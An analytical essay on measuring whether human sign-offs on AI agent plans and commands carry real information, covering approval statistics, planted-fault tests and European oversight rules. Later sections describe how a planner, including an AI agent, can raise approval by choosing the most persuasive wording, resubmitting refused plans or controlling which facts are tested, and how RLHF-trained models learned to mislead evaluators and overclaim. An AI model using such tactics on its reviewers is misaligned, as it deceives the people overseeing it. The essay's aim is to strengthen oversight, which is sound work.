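In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), thirty participants decided whether to accept plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans in each of four conditions and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones.

| Source of the plans | Plans that were correct | Correct decisions (out of 2) |
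|---|---|---|
| Conventional planning program | 100% | 1.76 |
| Language model | 50% | 1.52 |
| Language model with explanation | 50% | 1.76 |
| Language model with refinement | 50% | 1.38 |

Explanations significantly improved people's decisions (p = 0.020) but had no clear effect on how much they trusted the planner. Each explanation included a verdict on the plan, such as a statement that it achieved its goal, and participants read this before deciding. In the condition without explanations, they decided before learning whether the plan was correct. The experiment therefore measured how often people follow a correct answer they have just read, and participants went against it about 12 percent of the time. The result doesn't show that a better presentation helps people judge plans.

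Refinement let participants pick a step from which the language model would rewrite the plan. This changed the plan itself, so it doesn't test the effect of presentation either. Participants made slightly fewer correct decisions than with the unrefined plans, but their trust afterwards was higher, at 4.45 out of 7 compared with 3.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may check a plan less carefully if they think the planner has corrected itself. This is plausible, but confirming it would need a much larger study.

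The high score for the conventional program is also hard to interpret, because all its plans were correct. Someone who accepted every plan without reading it would have scored 2 out of 2, so that condition provides no information about oversight.

### What newer studies have varied

Several newer experiments ask people to approve or reject an AI system's proposals, but most keep the description fixed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) took people through a simulated day with an assistant that proposed 18 actions. All the groups read the same descriptions, but they differed in which actions needed permission, which ran automatically and which the system blocked. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) randomly assigned students to different ways of responding to eight AI writing suggestions, some with planted flaws. One group of 65 had to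 justify each decision in writing, another 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and a third group of 66 could accept or reject them all at once. This tests how to ask for a decision, which could well affect how carefully people read, but the suggestions stayed the same.

Two studies of AI planning did vary the explanations. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), a language model adapted the tone, detail and format of its explanations to the reader. Afterwards, non-experts and AI experts were more likely to accept explanations like the adapted ones, but experts in the subject of the plan were not. That hints at a decider × presentation interaction. However, participants judged the explanations rather than the plans, and someone can like the explanation of a plan they would refuse. Participants also struggled to tell whether an explanation was short or long when they had nothing to compare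 it with, so they may have missed some of the intended differences.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) compared explanations from a language model with a more basic interface. People rated the language model's explanations clearly higher, but showed only a trend towards reaching an acceptable plan in fewer steps with them. Even a clear reduction in steps would not have shown that wording was responsible, because a conversation can also bring out new facts.

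Other research on permissions has focused on the decider and the circumstances. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) examined demographics, concern about privacy and the context of the request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said in interviews and a survey that their decisions depend on the task, the environment, the scope and risk of the action, and whether they can undo it. These self-reports would miss any effect of wording that the practitioners hadn't noticed.

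No published study seems to have crossed deciders, plans and presentations for approvals of AI plans, so there is no full set of variance components for these approvals, and nobody can say from data whether the choice of manager or the choice of description matters more. The gap matters because the amount of information shown at the moment of decision is one of six basic choices in designing an approval system, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

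The experiment by Hossain and colleagues comes closest. Volunteers judged requests from a fixed set of scenarios, so the data could show how much decisions vary between requests and between people who use the same screen. But the data can't show whether the ledger helps some people more than others, because nobody used both the ledger and the log. Rotating volunteers through the screens would fix this without more volunteers. If each of the 80 people judged three requests on each of the four screens, every screen would still get 240 decisions.

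When people rotate through whole screens, what they learn on one can affect how they use the next, a problem that rotating wordings mostly avoids. Someone who has read a few of the ledger's consequence statements may start to look for the same pattern in a plain log, which would make the log seem better than it is. The experimenter could check for this by comparing people who used the log first with people who had already used the ledger.

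The experiment also doesn't test the kind of presentation effect seen in the shop's two migration requests. The experiment's log and ledger organise the facts differently, but neither is written to make the action sound attractive. No study described here has compared how often people approve the same AI plan when it is described soothingly and when it is described bluntly, with every relevant fact in both descriptions.

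## Which numbers show that a sign-off means something?

An organisation can measure how much its own approvals mean without waiting for a published study. If it rotates descriptions among deciders, presents some requests twice and includes plans of known quality, it will have the data for six measures.

| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plan share | V(plan)/V(total) | Several deciders judging the same plans |
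| Presentation share | V(presentation)/V(total) | Each plan in several equivalent descriptions, assigned at random |
| Flip rate | Decisions that change with a new description, minus those that change with the same one | Deciders judging some plans twice |
| Dependability coefficient | V(plan)/[V(plan) + absolute error] | Same as for the two shares |
| Oversight information, as a fraction | I(decision; plan quality)/H(plan quality) | Decisions on plans already classified as sound or flawed |
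| Likelihood ratio of an approval | Approval rate of sound plans/approval rate of flawed plans | Same as for oversight information |

The two shares are on the yes-or-no scale. The first four measures don't require knowing which plans are sound, so they are easier to obtain but can't show whether approved plans are better than refused ones.

### Measures of what moves a decision

In the worked example, the plan share is only 18 percent, which is normal for single yes-or-no answers. A high plan share can mislead, because managers who check only the price of each plan would score 100 percent.

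The presentation share is 4.4 percent in the same example. It leaves out interactions, so it would be zero if technical wording raised approval of small migrations by 20 percentage points and lowered approval of an equal number of large ones by the same amount.

The flip rate does reflect those opposite effects, but its size is easy to misread. If a decider approves a plan with probability p under one description and q under the other, and the answers are independent, the flip rate net of occasion variation is (p − q)². Suppose new wording raises every probability of approval from 0.4 to 0.6. Then 52 percent of decisions change with the new wording and 48 percent change when the old wording is repeated, so the net flip rate is only 4 points. If the new wording instead turned a firm no into a firm yes in one case out of five, approvals would also rise by 20 points, but the net flip rate would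 be 20 points. The change in the approval rate is therefore worth reporting next to the flip rate.

In the worked example, the flip rate is 6 points, 4 of which come from the strict manager reading the flawed plan. An average of 6 points seems harmless, so the figures for sound and flawed plans should appear separately.

The dependability coefficient measures how reproducible the verdicts are. It rises when deciders share a blind spot, because they then agree on the plans they get wrong.

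### Measures of whether the decision tracks quality

Oversight information is easier to interpret as a fraction of the uncertainty about plan quality. In the worked example, where half the plans are flawed, a decision removes 0.133 of 1 bit, or 13 percent. If one plan in 100 were flawed and the managers approved sound and flawed plans at the same rates as before, a decision would remove 0.006 of 0.081 bits, or 7.5 percent. The fraction changes less than the number of bits does, but anyone who reports it should still give the proportion of flawed plans.

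Mutual information also doesn't show whether managers approve the sound plans or the flawed ones. Suppose flawed migrations cost less than sound ones because they leave out the backup, and the managers approve only the cheaper plans. Their decisions would score 100 percent because they perfectly separate flawed plans from sound ones, even though the managers approve all the flawed plans and reject all the sound ones.

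The likelihood ratio of an approval does show direction. By Bayes' rule,

> odds that an approved plan is sound = odds before the decision × likelihood ratio

In the worked example the ratio is 0.85/0.45, or 1.9. If nine plans in ten are sound, an approval raises the odds that a plan is sound from 9:1 to 17:1, and the probability from 90 to 94 percent. If the ratio is 1, approval gives no information about soundness. If it is below 1, an approved plan is less likely to be sound than the average plan.

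A strict decider who approves only one sound plan in ten still has an infinite ratio if they approve no flawed plans, so the ratio should be reported with the approval rate for sound plans. A small test can also produce an infinite ratio. If a manager catches all 20 flawed plans in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 percent, and with a 90 percent approval rate for sound plans, the ratio might be only 6.5.

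The table compares the worked example with five invented panels. Half the plans are flawed, and half the descriptions, chosen at random, are polished. For the price checkers, half the plans are cheap, and price is unrelated to quality.

| Panel | Plan share | Presentation share | Flip rate | Dependability, one decision | Oversight information | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 18% | 4% | 6 points | 0.18 | 13% | 1.9 |
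| All approve only cheap plans | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 1 |
| All approve only flawed plans | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0 |
| Half always approve, half always refuse | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| All approve only polished descriptions | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| All approve one sound plan in ten, at random, and no flawed ones | 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.05 | 5% | Infinite |

Each column gives at least one bad panel a perfect score or fails to distinguish two very different panels. The price checkers agree on everything but learn nothing about quality. The managers who always give the same answer are completely stable, but the plan doesn't affect their answers. The likelihood ratio comes closest to showing whether a sign-off means something, but you can't tell from a ratio of 1 what to fix. The first four measures distinguish the price checkers, who need different criteria, from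 the fourth panel, which needs different managers, and the fifth, which needs different descriptions.

### What an approved command is worth

Anthropic's August 2026 figures allow a rough calculation of the likelihood ratio, using the 97 percent approval rate for permission prompts and the 13.6 percent refusal rate for planted dangerous commands. The calculation combines ordinary users with paid testers and assumes that the everyday prompts were all safe, so it illustrates the ratio but doesn't measure it for either group.

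Suppose 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous.

| | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe commands | 9,603 | 297 |
| Dangerous commands | 86.4 | 13.6 |

The likelihood ratio is 0.97/0.864, or 1.12, so an approval multiplies the odds of danger by 0.89. The probability that a command is dangerous falls from 1 percent to 0.89 percent after an approval and rises to 4.4 percent after a refusal. On average, knowing the decision removes about 0.0015 of the 0.081 bits of uncertainty about whether a command is dangerous, or just under 2 percent.

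Mixing populations affects this result less than one might expect. The testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands, so even if they had approved every safe one, their approval would have multiplied the odds of danger by at least 0.864. The bigger uncertainty is whether ordinary users, with their own files at stake, would catch more of the dangerous commands. If they refused half of them, an approval would multiply the odds by 0.52. The figure for refusals is much less certain, since it would triple if people refused 1 percent of safe commands instead of 3.

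A session-wide average also leaves out a large change during the session. If refusals of safe commands stayed at 3 percent while the testers' catch rate fell from about 17 to about 5 percent, an early approval would multiply the odds of danger by 0.86 and a late one by 0.98. The information per decision would fall from 0.0023 bits to about 0.0001. An organisation that logs each request's position in the queue can calculate these figures separately for early and late requests, and might find that its last approvals of the day give almost no evidence of safety.

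Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more hasty testers from the start. Planting several harmless test commands at random points in each person's session would separate the two explanations, though anyone who spotted the first might watch for the next.

Anthropic also ran its automated check, called auto mode, on the same 1,053 commands, and it blocked 937 (89 percent). The testers refused 137 of those 937 (about 15 percent), but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed (5 percent). If someone reviewed only commands that the check had passed, the testers' overall catch rate of 13.6 percent would probably overstate what that person added.

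Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses such overlap as a coincident-failure ratio, which is the rate at which flaws get past both stages of work divided by the rate expected if the stages failed independently. Ghanem defines it for a system that writes software and a reviewer that checks it, but it also works for two reviewers. The testers and the automated check both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected by chance. This gives a ratio of 1.1, so some dangerous commands were evidently hard for both.

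### Why rejecting 39 percent of plans doesn't prove careful reading

Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents, which looks much better than the 3 percent rejection rate for permission prompts. At 39 percent, each decision can carry up to 0.965 bits of information, about five times the limit for permission prompts. How much it actually carries depends on which plans users reject.

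Suppose 20 of every 100 plans are unsuitable. The table gives three ways to reject 39.

| Unsuitable plans rejected | Suitable plans rejected | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 19 of 80 | Infinite |
| 7.8 of 20 | 31.2 of 80 | 1 |
| 0 of 20 | 39 of 80 | 0.51 |

All three groups have the same rejection rate, but the first catches every bad plan, the second does no better than rejecting plans at random, and the third does harm.

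A rejection can also be an ordinary step in planning. Someone who sends a plan back twice for small changes and accepts the third version has rejected two out of three, perhaps without finding anything unsafe. Planting flaws in plans, as Anthropic did with commands, would show how carefully people read the plans.

### Override rates and review times

Most organisations will start with a simpler measure, the override rate, which is how often a person goes against what a system proposes. Any approval log contains it, but a change in the rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic reported in an earlier engineering post that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August 2026, refusals had fallen from 7 to 3 percent. People may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of prompts may also have changed, because many users write rules that let some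 commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had created at least one such rule for shell commands.

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a guide from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS takes this as a reason to ask whether the officers were using their own judgment, but not as proof that they weren't.

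Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate. If the machine is sometimes wrong and the reviewer never overrides it, the reviewer isn't doing the job. But matching rates prove little. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 50, and another overrides 50 chosen at random, which on average include two or three of the wrong ones. Both reviewers' override rates match the 5 percent error rate.

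A low override rate can also come from fear. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, describes Polish employment offices where an algorithm sorted job seekers into categories. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and staff rarely corrected the algorithm's choices because they feared punishment for mistakes. Publishing each reviewer's override rate could have the same effect or lead reviewers to reject a few proposals just to look attentive.

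Review time is less useful because it can rule out careful reading but can't establish it. A manager who approves a 600-word plan after four seconds hasn't read it, but one who takes much longer may have been doing something else while the plan was open. Better layouts can also shorten reviews without making them worse. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people decided faster with the ledger than with the plain log and approved fewer unsafe requests, although the difference in unsafe approvals could be due to chance.

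Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose five tiers of autonomy for AI agents in finance and would use such indicators to help assign agents to them. An agent belongs to the tier in which a person approves every important action only if the logs show that reviewers take time, sometimes edit proposals and sometimes reject them. If people approve by reflex, the agent moves to a more autonomous tier, regardless of its settings. This is a sensible use of weak evidence, because logs can disprove a claim of careful review more easily than they can confirm it. The proposal is a working draft and sets no cutoff for "reflexive".

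### Planted faults

Hsu and colleagues also propose occasionally inserting wrong but harmless actions and intercepting any that reviewers approve. The share of these planted faults that reviewers catch is the most useful of the simple indicators, because it gives the approval rate of faulty plans, one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. The other is the approval rate of sound plans, which the organisation can estimate by having an expert check a sample of ordinary requests.

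Planted faults may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. For a reviewer who checks an AI system's work, Ghanem's ratio amounts to the miss rate on the system's own faults divided by the miss rate on faults from elsewhere. If a manager misses 20 percent of planted faults but 60 percent of the agent's own, the ratio is 3, and a test using only planted faults would greatly understate how often the manager misses real ones. The best test cases are therefore faults from the agent's own past work.

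Testing can also change what it measures. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this kind of test partly because it keeps people alert. The catch rate therefore measures how well screeners do when they know that fake weapons turn up regularly. If the airport stopped the tests, the rate might fall, but nobody would see the drop because the rate would no longer be measured.

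Deliberate errors also raise a safety concern. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that produces wrong outputs on purpose, but only in test environments, because it could lead to a real error in live use. The Dutch authority recommends recurring "mystery shopping" with misleading data or outputs, without restricting it to test environments. Anthropic's study suggests a way to reduce the danger. It replaced only the text of the prompt, so an approval never ran the dangerous command displayed. That works for a command on a screen, but a false medical recommendation might influence a doctor even after someone withdraws it.

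### What European regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Its Article 14, which AESIA's guide reproduces in full, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must be effective and proportionate to the risk, but the article specifies no measure of effectiveness or minimum score.

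*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines what it means for a law to mention automation bias explicitly. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias. This is a much weaker requirement than resistance, since a reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the obligations for high-risk systems have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. AESIA points to prEN 18229-1, a technical standard on logging, transparency and human oversight that was still in development when the agency revised its guide in December 2025.

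The one number in Article 14 applies to remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Two approvals are usually stronger evidence than one, but weaker than multiplying their likelihood ratios suggests. In the worked example, the strict manager's approval has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 and the lenient manager's has a ratio of 1.5, which multiply to 4.0. If both read the same description, the true combined ratio is 3.6, because a polished text can mislead them both. The EDPS notes that two people can judge in parallel without seeing each other's answer, which at least stops the second from copying the first.

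Data protection law restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so organisations have to show that a person's involvement is meaningful. The Dutch draft describes the rejection rate as a simple method and a starting point for further investigation. It also covers how long reviewers have, how many cases they handle a day and whether they detect planted errors. It sets no threshold for any of these and is not intended as a checklist. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* announced the resulting guidelines in July 2025.

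The EDPS, which says its guide is not a legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Read literally, this means an organisation has to compare decisions made with and without the reviewer, on cases where it knows the right answer, because an override rate alone can't show an improvement. Oversight information and the likelihood ratio also require such cases. The guide recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers depend on the system, but does not mention either measure.

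*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, likewise treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When the ICO looked at recruitment, employers told it that hiring managers reviewed applicants' automated scores and chose whom to take forward. But the employers couldn't consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores, and managers often seemed not to look at low-scoring applicants at all. A test that planted only undeserved high scores would have missed this, so it would also need to include good candidates with wrongly low scores.

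European guidance lists several measures, including rejection rates and responses to planted errors, but leaves organisations to decide what counts as good enough.

### Setting a threshold

A conventional cutoff, such as the coefficient of 0.80 that researchers expect for decisions about individual cases, is a poor substitute for that decision. The price checkers would pass it easily. A better threshold starts from what the two kinds of error cost. After an approval, going ahead is the cheaper choice only if the likelihood ratio exceeds

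> odds of a flaw before the decision × (cost of a flawed plan that goes ahead/cost of stopping a sound plan)

Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous, a dangerous command causes $10,000 of damage on average, and stopping a safe one wastes $5 of someone's time. The required ratio is then 1/99 × 2,000, or about 20. An approval with a ratio of 1.12 leaves a 0.89 percent chance of danger, so running the command has an expected loss of $89, compared with $5 for stopping it. If the damage were $200, the required ratio would be 0.4, and running every command without asking anyone would be cheaper than stopping them all.

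A review can be worth doing even when its approvals are unreliable. If each dangerous command would cause $10,000 of damage, the reviewers in the illustration prevent $136,000 of damage per 10,000 commands by refusing 13.6 dangerous ones. Refusing safe commands costs about $1,500, and the reviewers' time costs about $1,700 at ten seconds a prompt and $60 an hour. The review saves far more than it costs, but 86 dangerous commands still run, so the organisation should keep the reviewers and add another check.

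The option with the highest likelihood ratio is not always the best choice either. Anthropic's earlier post gives error rates for an automated check with two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of whatever it flags. The company tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
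|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 13.9 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.9 |

A pass from the quick filter is stronger evidence that an action is authorised, but the filter also blocks far more ordinary actions. If 100 of 10,000 actions are unauthorised, using the filter alone would catch about ten more of them and block about 800 more ordinary actions. Using the filter alone is better only if one missed unauthorised action does more harm than about 77 unnecessary blocks. That figure is rough because the test included only 52 unauthorised actions.

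The harm a block does depends on what happens next. When Anthropic's check refuses an action, the agent usually tries another way, so a mistaken refusal causes one retry. If a refusal ended a session that had been running for hours, the same error rate would do far more harm. The EDPS similarly distinguishes between fields, since wrongly flagging a bank payment annoys a customer, while missing a cancer may kill a patient. Ghanem gives most weight to whether an action can be undone, and leaves the thresholds to a named person who must record them. One organisation may well need several thresholds, with a low one for edits to a draft and a high one for deleting customer records.

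A demanding threshold also requires a large test. If reviewers approve 97 percent of safe commands, an organisation that wants to show a ratio of 20 has to establish that they approve fewer than 4.8 percent of dangerous ones. Establishing this with 95 percent confidence would take 61 planted dangerous commands if reviewers caught them all, and more if they missed any.

The proportion of dangerous commands is also uncertain, and it can't be calculated from an approval log. If experts examine 300 randomly chosen commands and find three dangerous ones, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent. With the costs above, the required ratio would then be between about 4 and 60. If the damage can't be undone, the organisation should plan for the upper end of that range until it has checked more commands.

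## What happens when the planner chooses the presentation?

A test that assigns descriptions at random measures how managers respond to a typical description. In everyday work, the planner (the engineer or AI agent that proposes the plan) writes the description and usually aims to get the plan approved. The test's variance shares can seriously understate how much presentation affects approvals in that setting.

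### Why the presentation share can fall to zero

The table uses the approval rates from the worked example to compare four ways of choosing the description.

| Description | Sound plan approved | Flawed plan approved | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Oversight information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 85% | 45% | 1.9 | 0.133 bits |
| Always plain | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 0.191 bits |
| Always polished | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.091 bits |
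| Polished only for the flawed plan | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 0.035 bits |

A planner who discovers that polish works will probably use it every time. Approval of the flawed plan then rises from 45 to 60 percent, and a decision provides less than half as much information as it would with plain descriptions. If one plan in ten were flawed, flawed plans would make up 6.9 percent of approvals, compared with 4.0 percent with plain descriptions. Yet presentation's share of the variance in the approval log falls from 4.4 percent to zero, because every description is polished. The polish instead raises the overall approval rate, and an auditor could easily attribute that increase to better plans.

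The last row is worse still. Polish helps the flawed plan more, so a planner with little time would do best to polish only that one. The log then contains both styles, but style and quality vary together, so their effects can't be separated. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since an engineer who is worried about a migration may take more trouble over the request.

### The best of several wordings

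Suppose the planner drafts k wordings of the same facts and sends the most persuasive one. If the effects of wordings follow a normal distribution and the planner can predict them perfectly, the average gain over a random wording is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution:

> gain in standard deviations = ∫ x k φ(x) Φ(x)^(k − 1) dx

Here φ is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ is the proportion of the curve below x.

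| Wordings to choose from | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 |

In the worked example, the presentation component is 0.01 and the plan × presentation component is 0.0025. Approval rates for different wordings of one plan therefore have a variance of 0.0125, or a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Choosing the best of five wordings adds 13 points to the approval rate, and choosing the best of ten adds 17. A plan that managers approve 45 percent of the time on average would reach 58 or 62 percent, although the two components make up only 5.5 percent of the total variance. Asking more managers to read the same wording wouldn't reduce this gain.

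Real planners predict the effects of wording imperfectly. The gain is proportional to the correlation between predicted and actual effects, so a planner whose predictions correlate at 0.5 would gain about 6 points from choosing among five wordings.

A planner can also test the drafts, but the winner's score will then overstate its true approval rate. If the planner tries ten wordings on 20 decisions each, the winner will score about 69 percent, while its true rate will average about 57 percent. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this kind of disappointment in decisions based on uncertain estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends combining each estimate with a prior distribution using Bayes' rule, which in this example pulls the winner's score about halfway back towards the average.

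In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that luck affects rankings on Chatbot Arena. They entered two identical copies of an AI model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places without improving the model. Two different versions of another model scored 1,097 and 1,059. The researchers, some of whom work for a company that competes on the site, also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. They recommend publishing every version's score and limiting how many a developer can test at once.

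The equivalent for approvals would be a log of every wording the planner tried, including those in refused requests. The crudest way to select a favorable decision is to resubmit a refused plan. If managers approve a flawed plan 45 percent of the time and each decides independently, a planner who can submit it up to three times will get it approved 83 percent of the time. A sound plan would almost always be approved within three tries, so eventual approval would be only 1.2 times as likely for a sound plan as for a flawed one.

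Selecting for persuasiveness also works on people in practice, though the measured gains are modest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which AI models tried to change the political opinions of 76,977 British adults. In some conversations, a second AI model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates by predicting which would be most persuasive. With open models, this moved opinions by an extra 2.32 points on a 100-point scale. It also reduced the proportion of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

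The gain averaged only 0.63 points with the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies may have varied less. That would fit the formula, in which the gain is proportional to the standard deviation. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. If approvals work similarly, a planner would gain little by learning each manager's tastes, but political opinions are very different from decisions about databases.

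### Choosing what a perfect decider gets to know

A perfectly careful manager would give the same answer to every wording of the same facts. But planners often choose which facts to establish, and Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that this choice can steer even such a manager.

In their example, a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

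The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict 30 percent of defendants if the investigation always revealed the truth. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all.

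The judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if the judge had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence. Yet the verdicts carry 0.281 bits of information about guilt, or 32 percent of the initial uncertainty, compared with 13 percent for approvals in the worked example. The score for oversight information can therefore be respectable even when the decider gets no benefit from the evidence.

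The same calculation applies to plans. Suppose a proportion s of plans are sound, and a manager approves any plan whose probability of being sound is at least t. If s is below t, a planner who controls the testing can get up to s/t of the plans approved. With s at 30 percent and t at 50 percent, up to 60 percent of plans can be approved. A manager who required a probability of 90 percent would approve at most 33 percent, and only a tenth of those would be flawed.

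If s is already above t, the manager approves by default, so a planner who wants only approvals gains nothing by revealing information. Permission prompts may often be like this. If 99 in 100 commands are safe and the user requires only 95 in 100 to be safe, the user will approve every time, even when the prompt is uninformative.

A study of rewording would miss all of this. The judge would give the same verdict however the prosecutor phrased the result, so the flip rate and the presentation share would both be zero. The judge also uses all the information in the report, but the prosecutor has limited how much it contains. To detect the problem, someone has to ask which other tests the planner could have run.

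The theory assumes that the prosecutor can't distort or hide the result. It also assumes that deciders understand how the information was generated (see the review by Kamenica, 2019). But managers may not know which tests an engineer decided against. An engineer who can run five tests and report only the most favourable has more freedom than the prosecutor, unless the manager treats a missing test as a bad sign.

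AI models can apply the theory in ordinary conversation. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared persuasion based on it with simpler attempts, mostly using other AI models as the listeners. In one setting, the two strongest persuaders won acceptance 98 percent of the time with the best version and about 60 percent with the simplest approach. Some smaller models gained little or nothing. The study measured how often listeners accepted, but not whether they were right to accept.

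### Training on approval

Choosing the best draft affects one request, but training an AI model on human approval can affect everything it writes afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that this kind of training could raise approval without making answers more correct. They gave people three minutes to judge answers to questions about long texts, or ten minutes to judge computer programs. Training barely changed correctness in any of the three setups.

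| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, signal built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, signal from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, signal from two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These results need a large qualification. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found that the training code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. The model that scored the answers never saw the texts. When the replicators supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They reran only the second setup in the table and did not repeat the human evaluations. Wen and colleagues told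 them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

The replicators still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The two sets of results suggest that this danger depends on what the AI model and its evaluator can see. If neither can find the right answer, training can improve only how convincing the answer sounds. When both had the full text, giving the right answer became a good way to win approval.

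Later experiments support the general concern in a different setting. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping assistants from the same AI model. One learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after a simulated purchase had revealed part of the outcome. Another AI model supplied the ratings during training, but 200 people then tested the assistants.

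| Result with human shoppers | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Shoppers who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Nobody could have told the two assistants apart by their immediate ratings. An organisation could apply the same idea by asking managers to judge a sample of approved plans again once the results are known, though it would learn nothing about the plans they refused.

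*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what such assistants claimed about products. Before training on immediate satisfaction, an assistant said that a product had the feature the customer wanted in 87.5 percent of cases where it did and 11.8 percent of cases where it didn't. After training, the figures were 97.8 and 67.9 percent. The likelihood ratio of a positive claim therefore fell from 7.4 to 1.4. Tests suggested that the AI model's internal estimates were still largely accurate but that its claims reflected them less closely. A manager would learn much less from a similar agent's description, however carefully they read it.

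The ratings used in training can contain the same noise as other approvals. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from human feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Some of those raters may also have held different views from the others. But if part of a rating comes from how someone asked the question, training will teach an AI model to satisfy that part too.

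*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to limit the damage by telling the AI model during training how strict its evaluator is. In one experiment with a flawed reward, this cut false positives, the study's measure of sycophancy, from 47.9 to 21.6 percent and raised accuracy from 51.5 to 73.8 percent. The model had a lower false-positive rate when told its evaluator was strict. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the original model's sycophancy, so a developer would have to test each trained model before relying on the method.

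### Correcting the measurement

An organisation that can't control how planners write can still report the result for the least favourable presentation alongside the average. If the claim is that approvals are good evidence, the least favourable presentation is the one that makes an approval the weakest evidence. In the worked example, this is the polished description, where an approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, compared with 1.9 on average.

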